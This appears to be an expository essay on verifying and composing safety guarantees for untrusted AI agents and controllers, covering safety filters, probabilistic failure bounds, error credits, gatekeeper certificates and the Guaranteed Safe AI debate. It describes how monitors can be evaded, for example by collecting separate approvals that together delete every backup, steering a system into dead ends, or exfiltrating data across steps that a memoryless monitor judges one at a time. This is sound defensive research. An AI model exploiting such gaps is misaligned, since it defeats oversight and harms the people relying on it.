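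Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use backup plans to check the actions of an untrusted learning algorithm. Their *predictive safety filter* searches for a plan that stays within the constraints, ends in a known safe set and has a first action as close as possible to the proposed one. If the plan can start with exactly the proposed action, the filter applies that action. Otherwise it substitutes the first action of the plan it found. If it finds no new plan, it continues with the rest of the previous one. Wabersich and Zeilinger certify an action as safe only if the system remains safe from then on when that action is applied and the filter selects every later action.

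The terminal set can be small, but the filter may then find no valid plan from some safe states. Suppose the car's terminal set contains only states in which it has stopped before the obstacle. Stopping from 20 m/s takes four seconds, so a filter that plans three seconds ahead finds no valid plan at 45 m, although the car has enough room to stop. With d ≥ v²/10 as the terminal set, planning one second ahead is enough. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) states that using only resting states can drastically reduce the set of states from which the controller works.

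### Certified Speculative Execution

*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies step-by-step verification to plans from language models. In one task, the model charges and discharges a battery within the limits of the battery and the grid. In another, called unit commitment, it decides which power generators should run.

The model drafts several actions at once. A trusted verifier simulates them in order and stops at the first one that breaks a constraint. A separate test uses estimated future costs to cut off actions that are feasible but too expensive. The system carries out the longest initial part of the draft that passes both tests. If even the first action fails, the system gets one action from a trusted but slow solver and verifies it before applying it.

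In the battery task, a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 broke a constraint in 49 of 50 episodes when its actions ran without verification, and a smaller version did so in all 50. With verification, neither applied an infeasible action. Four other models broke no constraints even without verification, but their plans cost much more than the solver's, and the cost test removed most of the excess. For unit commitment, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model made the system 2.96 times as fast per episode, on average, as calling the solver at every step, but the schedules cost 2.1% more.

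Zhou and colleagues also prove that every applied action is feasible, whatever the source proposes. The system applies only actions the verifier has accepted, and if the verifier rejects the draft, the solver supplies an acceptable action. The proof explicitly assumes that at every reachable state, the solver returns a feasible action that the verifier accepts.

The verifier's check alone keeps infeasible actions from running. The assumption ensures that the system always has an action it may take next. Suppose the car's verifier checks only d ≥ 0. It accepts a second at constant speed, which leaves 25 m, and then a second of braking, which leaves 7.5 m at 15 m/s. Braking for another second would take 12.5 m, so every action now fails the check, including the solver's. The car hits the obstacle even though every action the verifier accepted satisfied the rule.

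The assumption excludes such dead ends. In control terms, it requires the states reachable through accepted actions to form a controlled invariant set. Anyone who applies the method to another task has to establish that this holds there, for example by having the verifier check d ≥ v²/10 instead of d ≥ 0.

This can take some work in unit commitment, for example, because a generator that has just shut down must stay off for a minimum time. A schedule may therefore meet demand now but leave too little capacity for the next rise in demand. The runs without violations are consistent with the assumption but do not prove it for every state a different draft might reach.

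Zhou and colleagues' attacks do not test this point directly. One attacker knew the whole system and tried to cause violations, but the verifier rejected all its drafts, so the solver chose every action and the system saved no time. Other attackers proposed feasible actions that were as expensive as possible. A harder test would use an attacker that proposes only acceptable actions, chosen to steer the system towards a state with no acceptable action left.

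### What an invariant costs

The largest controlled invariant set can be very hard to compute. Schoellig and colleagues describe *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which approximates the set on a grid of states. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the car's two variables, distance and speed, but a trillion for six variables.

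A *barrier function* avoids the grid. It is a function b that is at least 0 exactly on the chosen safe set, paired with a limit on how much b may fall in one step. The car's margin d − v²/10 can serve as b. Once b is known, checking an action takes little computation, but Schoellig and colleagues note that barrier functions are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems and usually cover only part of the largest safe set.

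A verifier whose set is smaller than necessary rejects harmless actions. In the extreme case, the states in which the car has stopped before the obstacle form a controlled invariant set, and a verifier that requires the car to stay in that set never lets it move. A similar problem arises when software agents have very general tools. If an agent may run any command on a server, an assertion is an inductive invariant only if no command can make it false, which excludes most useful assertions about files or backups. The company has to restrict the tool or give the gatekeeper a precondition that it can check for each command.

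Cautious assumptions in the model have the same effect. If the verifier assumes that the car brakes at only 4 m/s², it requires 50 m for stopping from 20 m/s and classifies the car as unsafe at 45 m. Assuming 5 m/s² would be dangerous on a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s².

Feng and colleagues reduce this loss by starting the shield with a cautious bound on the braking rate and tightening it as measurements come in while the system runs. If the guaranteed rate rises from 4 to 4.5 m/s², the distance required at 20 m/s falls from 50 m to about 44 m, and the car at 45 m becomes acceptable. Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds can only make the invariant more permissive, so a state that the shield has already accepted never becomes unsafe because of new measurements.

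## Joining guarantees that hold only with high probability

Every triple so far has been either true or false, but many of an AI agent's steps have only a weaker guarantee, for instance that a copy is readable in at least 99% of cases. Dalrymple and colleagues accept verifiers that prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. A verifier can chain such bounds almost as it chains ordinary triples. The intermediate assertions must still match, and the verifier adds the steps' failure bounds together.

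### A triple with a failure probability

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, attach a number β to the triple. The statement

{P} S {Q} up to β

means that from every state that satisfies P, the probability that S finishes in a state that violates Q is at most β. P and Q are still ordinary assertions about single states, and only the step is random. For steps without randomness, β = 0 gives Hoare's original logic. Runs that never finish do not count as failures, so this is a form of partial correctness.

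As before, one may strengthen P or weaken Q, and one may also raise β. The rule for sequences is:

from {P} S₁ {Q} up to β₁ and {Q} S₂ {R} up to β₂, infer {P} S₁; S₂ {R} up to β₁ + β₂.

The derivation starts from any state that satisfies P. If the run ends with R false, then either Q was false after S₁, or Q was true and S₂ failed to establish R. The first case has probability at most β₁. In the second case, S₂ started in some state t that satisfies Q, and from each such t it fails to establish R with probability at most β₂. The average over the possible states t is also at most β₂, so the total probability of failure is at most β₁ + β₂.

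In the backup example, let chance now decide whether the new copy is readable. From n = 1, copy leaves an unreadable file with probability at most 0.01. Suppose also that delete sometimes removes two backups instead of one, with probability at most 0.002. Then

{n = 1} copy {n = 2} up to 0.01

{n ≥ 2} delete {n ≥ 1} up to 0.002

are both true, n = 2 implies n ≥ 2, and the company loses its last backup with probability at most 0.012.

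In a longer chain, the first step whose postcondition fails started in a state that satisfied its precondition, so the probability that step i is the first to fail is at most βᵢ. The sum of the βᵢ therefore bounds the probability that at least one assertion along the way fails. If every assertion implies the safety rule n ≥ 1, the sum also bounds the probability that the rule is broken at any point between steps or at the end.

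### Why the sum needs no independence

If each of a hundred steps fails with probability at most 0.001, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.1, the sum of the bounds. If the failures were independent and each had probability exactly 0.001, that probability would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0952, so the sum is only about 0.005 too high in this case.

The derivation does not assume independence. The bound for S₂ holds from every state that satisfies Q, so it doesn't matter which of those states S₁ tends to produce, or why. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves that even the figure of 0.0952 does not require independence. It is enough that each step fails with probability at most 0.001 given that all earlier steps succeeded, which the triples guarantee.

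The plain sum is useful when one knows only how often each step fails across all runs. Suppose each run of a hundred steps starts by drawing a random number from 1 to 1,000, and step i fails exactly when the number is i. Each step fails in 0.1% of runs, and no two fail in the same run, so 10% of runs contain a failure, which matches the sum. If every step instead fails when the number is 1, only 0.1% of runs contain a failure. The sum is still a valid upper bound, but it is a hundred times too high.

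Li compared two ways to bound the failure rate of a two-stage pipeline in which language models first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. Directly measuring how often at least one stage failed gave a bound 13.7% tighter than adding the two stages' separate bounds. With too small a sample, however, the direct measurement did worse than adding.

Barthe and colleagues illustrate a long chain with the Sparse Vector algorithm, which reports whether each of Q queries to a private database has a value above a threshold t. To protect privacy, it adds random noise to t at the start and later to the value of each query. The intermediate assertion is that the noisy threshold is close to t. The first step establishes this except with probability β/(Q + 1). If the assertion holds before a query, then it still holds afterward and the answer is approximately correct, again except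 with probability β/(Q + 1). The Q + 1 bounds add up to β. With 99 queries and β = 0.1, there are 100 steps, each with a failure probability of at most 0.001.

Whoever asks the queries may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, so the steps are far from independent. An agent's actions also depend on earlier results. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same argument to language models, where states and error probabilities may depend arbitrarily on earlier steps. *Raven* (2026) describes a framework for combining agents and adds up the failure bounds of the operations in a plan. Its result assumes that each provider meets its contract in the context where the framework calls it.

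Long sequences remain a problem because the failure bounds add up. An ordinary inductive invariant covers any number of actions, but if each action may break the invariant with probability up to 0.001, the summed bound reaches 1 after a thousand actions and no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total to at most 0.01 over 10,000 actions, each action would need a bound of one in a million. For a sequence with no end, the bounds have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, for example 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on.

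### The assertions still have to match

Suppose copy's certificate guarantees only n ≥ 1, except with probability 0.01, while delete still fails with probability at most 0.002 when it starts from n ≥ 2. Adding the two numbers does not bound the failure probability of the sequence, because n ≥ 1 does not imply n ≥ 2. For example, a copy tool that never writes a readable file meets this contract, since the old backup keeps n at 1. Delete then starts from n = 1 and leaves n = 0, so the sequence fails every time even though both bounds are true.

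The bound on the second action's failure probability applies only when that action starts in a state that satisfies its precondition. If the first action's postcondition does not imply that precondition, the two small failure probabilities give no bound on the probability that the sequence fails.

One step can have several true triples, so we have some choice about where to put the uncertainty. Copy satisfies both "n ≥ 1 up to 0" and "n = 2 up to 0.01". The second postcondition is stronger and has a larger failure bound, but delete needs it.

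*Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi, 2018) automates this choice. Its method uses program synthesis to select what to assume about each random step and how much failure probability to allow for that assumption. Craig interpolation then derives the intermediate assertions and their failure probabilities. In one example, a program tosses a fair coin, then sets y to true with probability p after heads and p/2 after tails. The goal is that y is false. A proof that assumes nothing about the coin, and only that y is false, bounds the failure probability by p after heads and p/2 after tails. Since only one branch runs, the larger bound, p, covers the program. Also assuming heads in the first branch would raise that branch's bound to 0.5 + p, because the coin lands tails with probability 0.5.

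### Bounds and measured success rates

A tool's test results usually give a success rate averaged over the test cases. A triple's β has to hold from *every* state that satisfies the precondition. The difference matters because the previous action determines which of those states the tool starts from.

Suppose testers run delete on 10,000 states with two backups, and it removes both in 20 of them, for a measured failure rate of 0.002. Suppose also that the tool selects files by date, and the 20 failures are exactly the cases in which both backups had the same date. If copy gives the new file the old one's date, every deletion that follows a copy removes both backups. The same delete tool then has a failure rate of 1 after a copy.

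The
 triple {n = 2} delete {n ≥ 1} up to β is true only with β = 1, because some states with n = 2 always lead to failure. Adding "the dates differ" to the precondition makes β = 0 enough, but the chain then requires copy to guarantee different dates. A measured failure rate can also support a bound if something limits how much more common each state can be after copy than in the test. If no state is more than five times as common, the failure rate after copy is at most five times the measured 0.002, or 0.01.

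Research on reinforcement learning uses both probabilities that hold from every entry state and probabilities averaged over entry states. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) divides a task among subsystems with entry and exit conditions. Each subsystem must succeed with at least a set probability from every entry state, and its exit states must be valid entry states for whatever can follow. This matches the triple with β. But *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), an earlier paper in the same line of work, estimates these probabilities from 300 runs that start in randomly sampled entry states. Even if all 300 runs succeeded, they would only show that the average failure rate over states sampled this way is below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

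The shift is a long-standing problem in imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's demonstrations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that one mistake can take the learner into situations the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in language models. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. On every turn, it received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still be free of mistakes after 15 turns, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% by then. This happened partly because the models saw their own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and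 colleagues inserted more errors into the history, accuracy on later turns fell further.

Models that reason before they answer did not have this weakness, so the numbers are a poor guide to current agents. They still show how misleading it can be to use a first-turn success rate as a bound for later turns. The usual formula for independent errors is not a safe substitute either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls it "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

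Statistical guarantees can fail in the same way. Li used a method that gives a set of possible labels, guaranteed to contain the right one in at least 90% of cases if new cases resemble the calibration data. On network traffic from a different dataset, the sets missed the right label every time, even where the classifier's top guess was right 78% of the time. Almost all the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the failure. The shift here came from a change of dataset rather than an earlier action, but the guarantee depends on the same assumption.

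*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of this kind for language-model agents. The first layer checks the plan against the user's intent and policies, the second checks whether the system is certified for the current environment, and the third supervises execution. Each layer's guarantee implies the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee holds with probability 0.99, at least 97% of runs are safe.

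They concede that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably. Each step of an agent depends on the context before it, which violates the assumptions of standard estimates, and any change to the underlying model requires new measurements. The rule for joining bounds is therefore much more reliable than the probabilities it would be applied to.

### Error credits

The sequence rule can overestimate the risk when a failure requires two things to go wrong. Suppose copy writes an unreadable file with probability 0.01, and the test restore, check, wrongly passes an unreadable file with probability 0.05. Delete is reliable. The company loses its last backup only if both copy and check go wrong, which has probability 0.0005. The best bound the sequence rule can give is 0.01. The proof can either assert that the copy is readable, which fails with probability 0.01, or assume nothing about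 the copy and accept a failure probability of 0.05 at the check.

Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues (2024), in *Error Credits*, solve this with a separation logic called Eris, in which the remaining failure budget is itself an assertion. Write credit(ε) for a budget of ε. If someone proves {credit(ε)} S {Q}, then S violates Q with probability at most ε. Three rules govern the credits:

- A verifier can split credit(a + b) into credit(a) and credit(b), and spend them on different steps.
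- At a random choice, the verifier can assign a different credit to each outcome, as long as the average, weighted by probability, does not exceed the credit before the choice.
- An outcome with credit(1) needs no further proof, because every probability is at most 1.

For the backup plan, the verifier can start with 0.0005 and move all of it to the bad outcomes:

| Point in the run | Credit |
|---|---|
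| before copy | 0.0005 |
| after copy, file readable | 0 |
| after copy, file unreadable | 0.05 |
| check rejects the unreadable file | 0 |
| check passes the unreadable file | 1 |

The averages are correct, since 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The verifier drops the last case, and n is 2 in every other run that reaches delete. For Smith and colleagues' coin program, the same averaging gives 0.75p instead of p.

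Multiplying these probabilities does not assume independence, but the 0.05 must hold for the unreadable files that copy actually produces. If copy sometimes omits a table that the test restore never reads, the check passes every such file and the true probability of losing the last backup is 0.01. Measuring the 0.05 on randomly damaged files would not reveal this.

Credits can also depend on results that are not known in advance. If a program makes between 0 and 100 calls, with each number equally likely, and each call needs a credit of 0.001, a starting credit of 0.05 is enough. A worst-case bound would be 0.1.

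A step can also save credit for later. Aguirre and colleagues consider a list stored in a block of memory where each write fails with a small probability ε. Most insertions need one write, but when the block is full, the program must move every element to a block twice as large. A contract with the exact bound would depend on how full the block is. Allotting 3ε of credit to every insertion avoids this. The insertion uses one ε for its own write and saves the other two for the next move.

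### Parallel steps and unknown code

Splitting an error budget in advance can fail when steps run in parallel. In *Modular Reasoning about Error Bounds for Concurrent Probabilistic Programs*, Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2025) give an example in which two processes each add a random number from 0 to 3 to a shared total. The total stays at 0 with probability 1/16, so the error budget is 1/16. If each process gets half of it, each can raise its 1/32 to at most 1/8 in the case where it draws 0. Together they then hold 1/4, which is too little to discard the case where both draw 0.

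The solution is to keep the whole credit in an invariant that both processes share. If the first process to draw gets 0, it raises the credit from 1/16 to 1/4, and the other then raises it to 1 if it also draws 0. The proof works for every order in which the processes can run.

*Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends credits to continuous quantities such as normally distributed noise. *Elton* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) extends them to programs that call unknown and possibly hostile code. In its introductory example, unknown code guesses a number, and the program then draws a secret from N + 1 equally likely values. A credit of 1/(N + 1) lets the verifier exclude the one draw that matches the guess.

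If the program draws the secret first and keeps it hidden, a correct guess is no more likely, but the standard rules of Eris cannot prove this because the verifier would have to choose which draw to exclude before the guess exists. Elton solves this by treating the secret as undrawn until the program needs its value. This is sound only if the unknown code has no access to the secret, so the proof must also establish what that code can read.

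## What a certificate that says only "safe" lets the next verifier assume

So far every certificate has included a postcondition, though some were too weak or held only with high probability. But a gatekeeper may be told only that copying the database was safe before the agent asks to delete the old backup. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that enforcement may block unsafe single actions "while leaving task-level safety unresolved". Whether the verdict on the copy leaves the safety of the whole task unresolved depends on what its issuer checked.

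### Four meanings of "safe"

A verdict on an action a stands for some triple {P} a {Q}, but the word "safe" gives neither P nor Q. The issuer might have established any of the following about copy:

| What "safe" means | Postcondition | May migrate run next? | May delete run next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy passed an undisclosed check | true | no | no |
| the end state breaks no listed rule | n ≥ 1 | yes | no |
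| copy preserves an inductive invariant I | I | if I implies n ≥ 1 | if I and the gatekeeper's own records imply n ≥ 2 |
| every permitted continuation is safe | W, defined below | if permitted | if permitted |

A certificate that says only "safe" doesn't disclose what was checked, which could be anything from a malware scan to a language model's opinion that the command looked harmless. It gives no postcondition stronger than true, and {P} a {true} holds for every action, harmful or not, so the next verifier learns nothing about the state. It cannot even assume n ≥ 1, which migrate needs. It may be able to work out the effect of copy from its own model, but it could have done that without the certificate.

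If "safe" means that the end state breaks no listed rule, the next verifier may assume only n ≥ 1. That is enough for migrate but not for delete, which needs n ≥ 2. Adding rules doesn't solve this in general, because the rules describe unacceptable states, and a state with a single backup is acceptable, even though it is unsafe to run delete there.

If copy preserves an inductive invariant I, and I held beforehand, the next verifier may assume I. *ToolGate* (2026), a framework for tool calls by language models, relies on an invariant in this way. For the backups, the assertion n ≥ 1 is inductive if the company permits deletion only when n ≥ 2, but the gatekeeper can then assume only n ≥ 1 and still has to check whether n ≥ 2.

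The invariant with a deletion counter, n ≥ c + 1 and c ≥ 0, is more useful. Suppose copying and test-restoring form one action, which adds 1 to both n and c if the restore succeeds and changes neither if it fails. The gatekeeper itself keeps the counter. If it finds c = 1, the invariant implies n ≥ 2, so the deletion can go ahead. A one-word verdict is enough here because everybody knows which invariant it refers to.

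The most generous meaning of "safe" is that no sequence of permitted actions from the present state ever breaks the rule. We can call this assertion W. A verifier that can assume W can approve any permitted action without a new proof, but the issuer may be unable to establish W. If the agent may delete at any time, no state satisfies W, because enough deletions bring n to 0. If the agent may only delete once and then migrate, W is n ≥ 2. The issuer then cannot certify copy, which might leave n = 1, but it can certify a successful check.

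W is the weakest inductive invariant that implies the rule. It is inductive because a permitted action from a state in W leads to another state in W, since every continuation from the new state is the rest of a continuation from the old one. It is the weakest because, if I is any inductive invariant that implies the rule, no permitted sequence starting in I can break the rule, so I implies W. An issuer can therefore prove W by finding any such I, without listing possible futures.

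### When the verdict is enough

Let Q be the certificate's postcondition, K everything else the verifier knows about the state when the next action starts, and P₂ the next action's precondition. The certificate is sufficient exactly when

Q and K together imply P₂.

If the implication holds, P₂ is true when the action starts. If it fails, some state satisfies Q and K but not P₂, and nothing the verifier knows rules that state out.

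So whether a verdict is sufficient can depend on what other information the verifier has. Suppose a monitoring service sends an alert whenever exactly one restorable backup is left, and no alert has arrived. A verifier that trusts the service can conclude that n ≠ 1. A certificate that copy broke no rule gives n ≥ 1, so together they give n ≥ 2, which is enough for the deletion. A certificate from an undisclosed check still isn't enough, because n could be 0.

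K may also make the certificate redundant. From the table of actions and the starting value n = 1, the verifier can calculate copy's strongest postcondition, which already implies n ≥ 1. A verdict helps a verifier with a complete model of the actions only if the issuer knew something about the state that the verifier doesn't, such as the value of ok.

Omitting the precondition P also causes trouble. If the company has two good backups, A and B, an issuer can truthfully approve deleting A and, separately, deleting B. Each approval corresponds to the true triple {n = 2} delete {n = 1}. An agent that collects both approvals and uses both leaves the company with no good backups, because the second deletion starts from n = 1. A certificate therefore has to include its precondition, and the gatekeeper has to establish that it holds in the state where the action will run.

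### Harm during an action

All four meanings concern what is true after the action finishes. When deleting and copying are separate steps, the gatekeeper can at least check the assertion between them. But if a single tool called refresh deletes the old backup and then writes a new, readable one, the gatekeeper has only the true triple {n = 1} refresh {n = 1}.

One remedy is to split refresh into its two steps. Another is to add a variable m to the model to record the lowest value of n so far. Refresh then ends with m = 0, which breaks the rule m ≥ 1, so an ordinary postcondition exposes the problem.

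The extra variable works only for runs that finish. If refresh hangs after the deletion, n stays at 0 and every partial-correctness triple about this run remains true. *Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics* (2026) points out that a loop invariant also constrains runs that never finish. Similarly, a proof that every indivisible step inside a tool preserves n ≥ 1 covers runs that hang. No such proof exists for refresh, because the deletion brings n to 0.

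### Observing the state before every action

A gatekeeper could avoid most of these difficulties by observing the state directly. If it observes n = 2 just before the deletion, then K alone implies n ≥ 2, regardless of what anyone certified about copy. Unlike an inherited postcondition, observation also catches errors in the model of copy and changes by other processes, provided that nothing intervenes between the observation and the deletion.

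Engineers already build systems this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a backup controller takes over from an unverified main controller when a monitor detects an imminent safety violation. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The monitor needs no certificate for the main controller's previous command.

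This is a good answer to the whole problem of inherited postconditions, and it may fully solve the problem for systems whose state is easy to measure. It is weaker when part of the state is hidden.

The number n counts *restorable* backups, but a gatekeeper that lists the files finds two after copy whether or not the new one is readable. It has to combine what it observes with what has happened before. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a state estimator for this purpose, which takes the history of actions and observations and returns the set of states that are still possible. For the backups, it works like this:

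| Event | Observation | States still possible |
|---|---|---|
| start | one file | n = 1 and ok; n = 1 and not ok |
| copy | two files | n = 2 and ok; n = 1 and not ok |
| check | restore succeeds | n = 2 and ok |

At each event, the estimator applies the action to every state in the previous row and then removes the results that contradict the observation. But applying the action to every possible state is just calculating the strongest postcondition. The inherited postcondition is back, and the estimator needs to know what copy does. If it has only the verdict "safe", it can exclude only what the observations exclude. Even a successful restore of the new file would then show just n ≥ 1, since the old file might be damaged. (The gatekeeper could test both files, if it has the time and a spare machine.)

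*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares shields for agents with unreliable perception. In one comparison, a shield that used only the current observation could reduce failures only by blocking almost all actions, while three methods that used the history balanced failures against blocked actions better. But in a refuelling task, one of these three methods had no failures at one setting and got stuck in 84% of runs. In another task, the most cautious method still failed in about a third of runs under one model of perception errors, because no shield can recover information the sensors didn't supply.

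Seeing the whole state doesn't prevent dead ends either. The verifier that let the car hold its speed for one more second could have had the car's exact position and speed and still allowed it. To prevent dead ends, a verifier has to check whether the system can still recover after the proposed action. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural network controllers prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

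Designs without a verified backup controller can fall back on the most recently computed safe trajectory. This trajectory is a kind of inherited guarantee, but it helps only if the earlier calculation correctly predicted the state from which the system must now follow it.

Rules about history are harder still, because the state of the environment may not show whether the relevant event happened. *Soteria* (2026), a system for verifying agents' plans, gives the rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking up the same reservation. The lookup changes nothing in the reservation system, so two runs can reach the same environment state with cancellation allowed in only one of them. The gatekeeper therefore has to keep a record. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) compiles rules of this kind into finite automata, whose current state summarises the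 part of the history that matters. If the record counts as part of the overall state, "the agent has looked up reservation x" becomes an ordinary precondition.

How much a gatekeeper loses without such a record has to be measured. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied runs in which an agent reads confidential data, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider, though no single step is obviously wrong. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and tested several monitors on 72 of the resulting runs, 38 of which contained a violation.

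| Monitor | Violations detected, of 38 | False alarms, of 34 safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| language model, one step at a time | 20 | 13 |
| language model, with the last three actions | 22 | 16 |
| cumulative record | 36 | 4 |

The cumulative record held three values: the most sensitive data read so far, the most powerful kind of tool used, and whether the actions were reversible. The comparison is biased in the record's favour, because much the same rules that update these values also labelled the runs. Those rules depend on which tools the agent uses, not on what it writes, so they cannot detect whether the agent removed the confidential details before sending an email. Still, a judge without memory cannot detect that the agent read a confidential file before sending an email, unless the email reveals it.

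A gatekeeper that relies on observation also can't approve a plan in advance, because it may discover that the deletion is unsafe only after seeing the result of copy. This does little harm to the backups, but if the company has already taken its service offline for the migration, it would have preferred to know beforehand. It needs postconditions for that.

### The dispute over gatekeepers

The main proposals for gatekeepers require guarantees that cover more than one step. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification, overestimating them where feasible. Their formal definition attaches the guarantee to a *policy*, a rule that chooses the next action based on the whole history of observations and actions. A certificate for a policy is close to the assertion W, except that it covers only the continuations that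 the policy would choose. Dalrymple likewise contrasts testing whether an answer is unsafe with a guarantee about whether a *trajectory* is unsafe, for every initial condition in some plausible family.

That family of initial conditions acts as a precondition, so the problem of joining guarantees returns whenever one verified policy takes over from another. Dalrymple and colleagues want the system to shut down or move to a safe mode when a limited verification period ends, unless somebody has verified it again. They recognise that switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, so they ask for a trustworthy backup system. They do not put it this way, but in Hoare's terms their design requires the policy's postcondition to imply the backup system's precondition.

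Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want powerful AI to run only as code that carries a proof of compliance, on hardware that checks a formal specification before it acts. Packages and functions can have their own proofs, and for critical infrastructure they want a guarantee that "not only individual systems but also their integration is safe". They also argue that splitting a proof makes it much easier to find. A proof of 40 binary symbols has about a trillion candidates, while two proofs of 20 symbols have about two million between them. The saving depends on knowing where to split, which for two consecutive program steps means having the intermediate assertion.

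The best-known critics raise other objections. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the position paper, quotes Andrew Dickson's objection that proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson also doubts that anyone can collect detailed enough data about initial conditions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality, and would rather analyse specific threats directly.

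Neither critic argues that correct proofs about separate steps fail to combine. Hatfield-Dodds comes closest, remarking that only "a trivial for-loop" separates a tool from an agent. Hatfield-Dodds means that tools will not stay tools for long, but this is also why a guarantee about one call is of limited use, since somebody will soon call the tool repeatedly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, for example, does not require complete data about the initial conditions. This seems right as far as it goes, and it fits Hoare's logic, where an assertion never has to describe the whole state.

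However, caution of this kind weakens postconditions, so a sound model can still be too vague to get a long plan approved. If the next step needs a temperature below 45 degrees, the model's true statement is not enough, and the gatekeeper must refuse even if the actual temperature is 30. The post accepts a similar drawback in its example of screening viruses by whether their proteins could help them enter human cells, which would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

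Dickson also expects any guarantees to hold only over short periods. The post's answer is the black-box Simplex design, in which the gatekeeper checks that the system will remain recoverable over at least the next two steps, and switches to the backup controller before the system leaves the recoverable region. This argument comes closer than any other in the dispute to specifying an intermediate assertion, "the backup controller can still bring the system to safety". The design needs a backup controller that can do so, which is easier to imagine for a car than for an agent halfway through rewriting a database.

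Errors in the world model also accumulate, much like the failure bounds of separate steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The post recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. In May 2026, Nora Ammann's revised programme thesis for ARIA stated that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. That judgement is about politics and doesn't settle the technical dispute.

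### Combining capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is not. A *capability* is something a system can do, and rules specify which capabilities together produce another. A set is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability. The theorem might seem to show that step-by-step verification cannot work.

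The proof needs only three capabilities. Let u₁ be the ability to read customer records, u₂ the ability to email outsiders, and f the forbidden ability to leak the records. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but a team with both can leak the records. Spera also shows that safe agents cannot form an unsafe team if every rule needs just one capability, because one of the agents could then produce alone anything the team can produce.

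Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and mentions privilege escalation in computer security as an older example. The paper reports that 42.6% of 900 tool-use runs from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several capabilities jointly. That figure measures how common such dependencies are, not how often combining agents is dangerous.

Combining capabilities differs from ordering steps. In Spera's model, a capability persists once a system has it, and taking a union of capabilities ignores order. Backups, however, can disappear, and the order of steps matters. If ok is true, copying and then deleting keeps n at 1 or more, while deleting and then copying passes through n = 0. Both plans use the same two capabilities, so Spera's model does not distinguish them. The theorem also does not contradict Hoare's rule of composition, which never joins two proofs merely because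 each step is safe by itself.

Spera concludes that any architecture which validates components individually and then composes them has no formal guarantee of safety. This is too strong if the validation includes contracts and someone checks that they fit together. The first agent's certificate shows that a system whose only capability is u₁ cannot reach f. Once a second agent contributes u₂, that precondition is false and the certificate no longer applies. If the rules are known, Spera's algorithm can catch this by computing everything the combined capabilities can produce, in time proportional to the size of the rule set.

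## Testing whether contracts are strong enough to chain

A certificate can include a full contract and still be almost as uninformative as one that says only "safe", because many contracts that pass verification guarantee very little. Anyone adding a step after S therefore needs to know how much S's contract guarantees. In 2026, researchers published several tests for this, along with systems in which language models write contracts for functions that depend on one another.

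### Weak and strong contracts

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, examine contracts for methods written in Dafny. They consider only deterministic methods, which always give the same output for the same input. The output includes any changes the method makes to the state, as well as the values it returns. For a contract with precondition P and postcondition Q, let A(x) be the set of outputs that Q permits for the input x. The contract is

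- *strong* if some input satisfies P, and A(x) contains exactly one output for every such input;
- *weak* if A(x) contains more than one output for some input that satisfies P;
- *vacuous* if no input satisfies P;
- *infeasible* if A(x) is empty for some input that satisfies P.

Unlike "stronger" and "weaker", which compare two assertions, these labels apply to a single contract.

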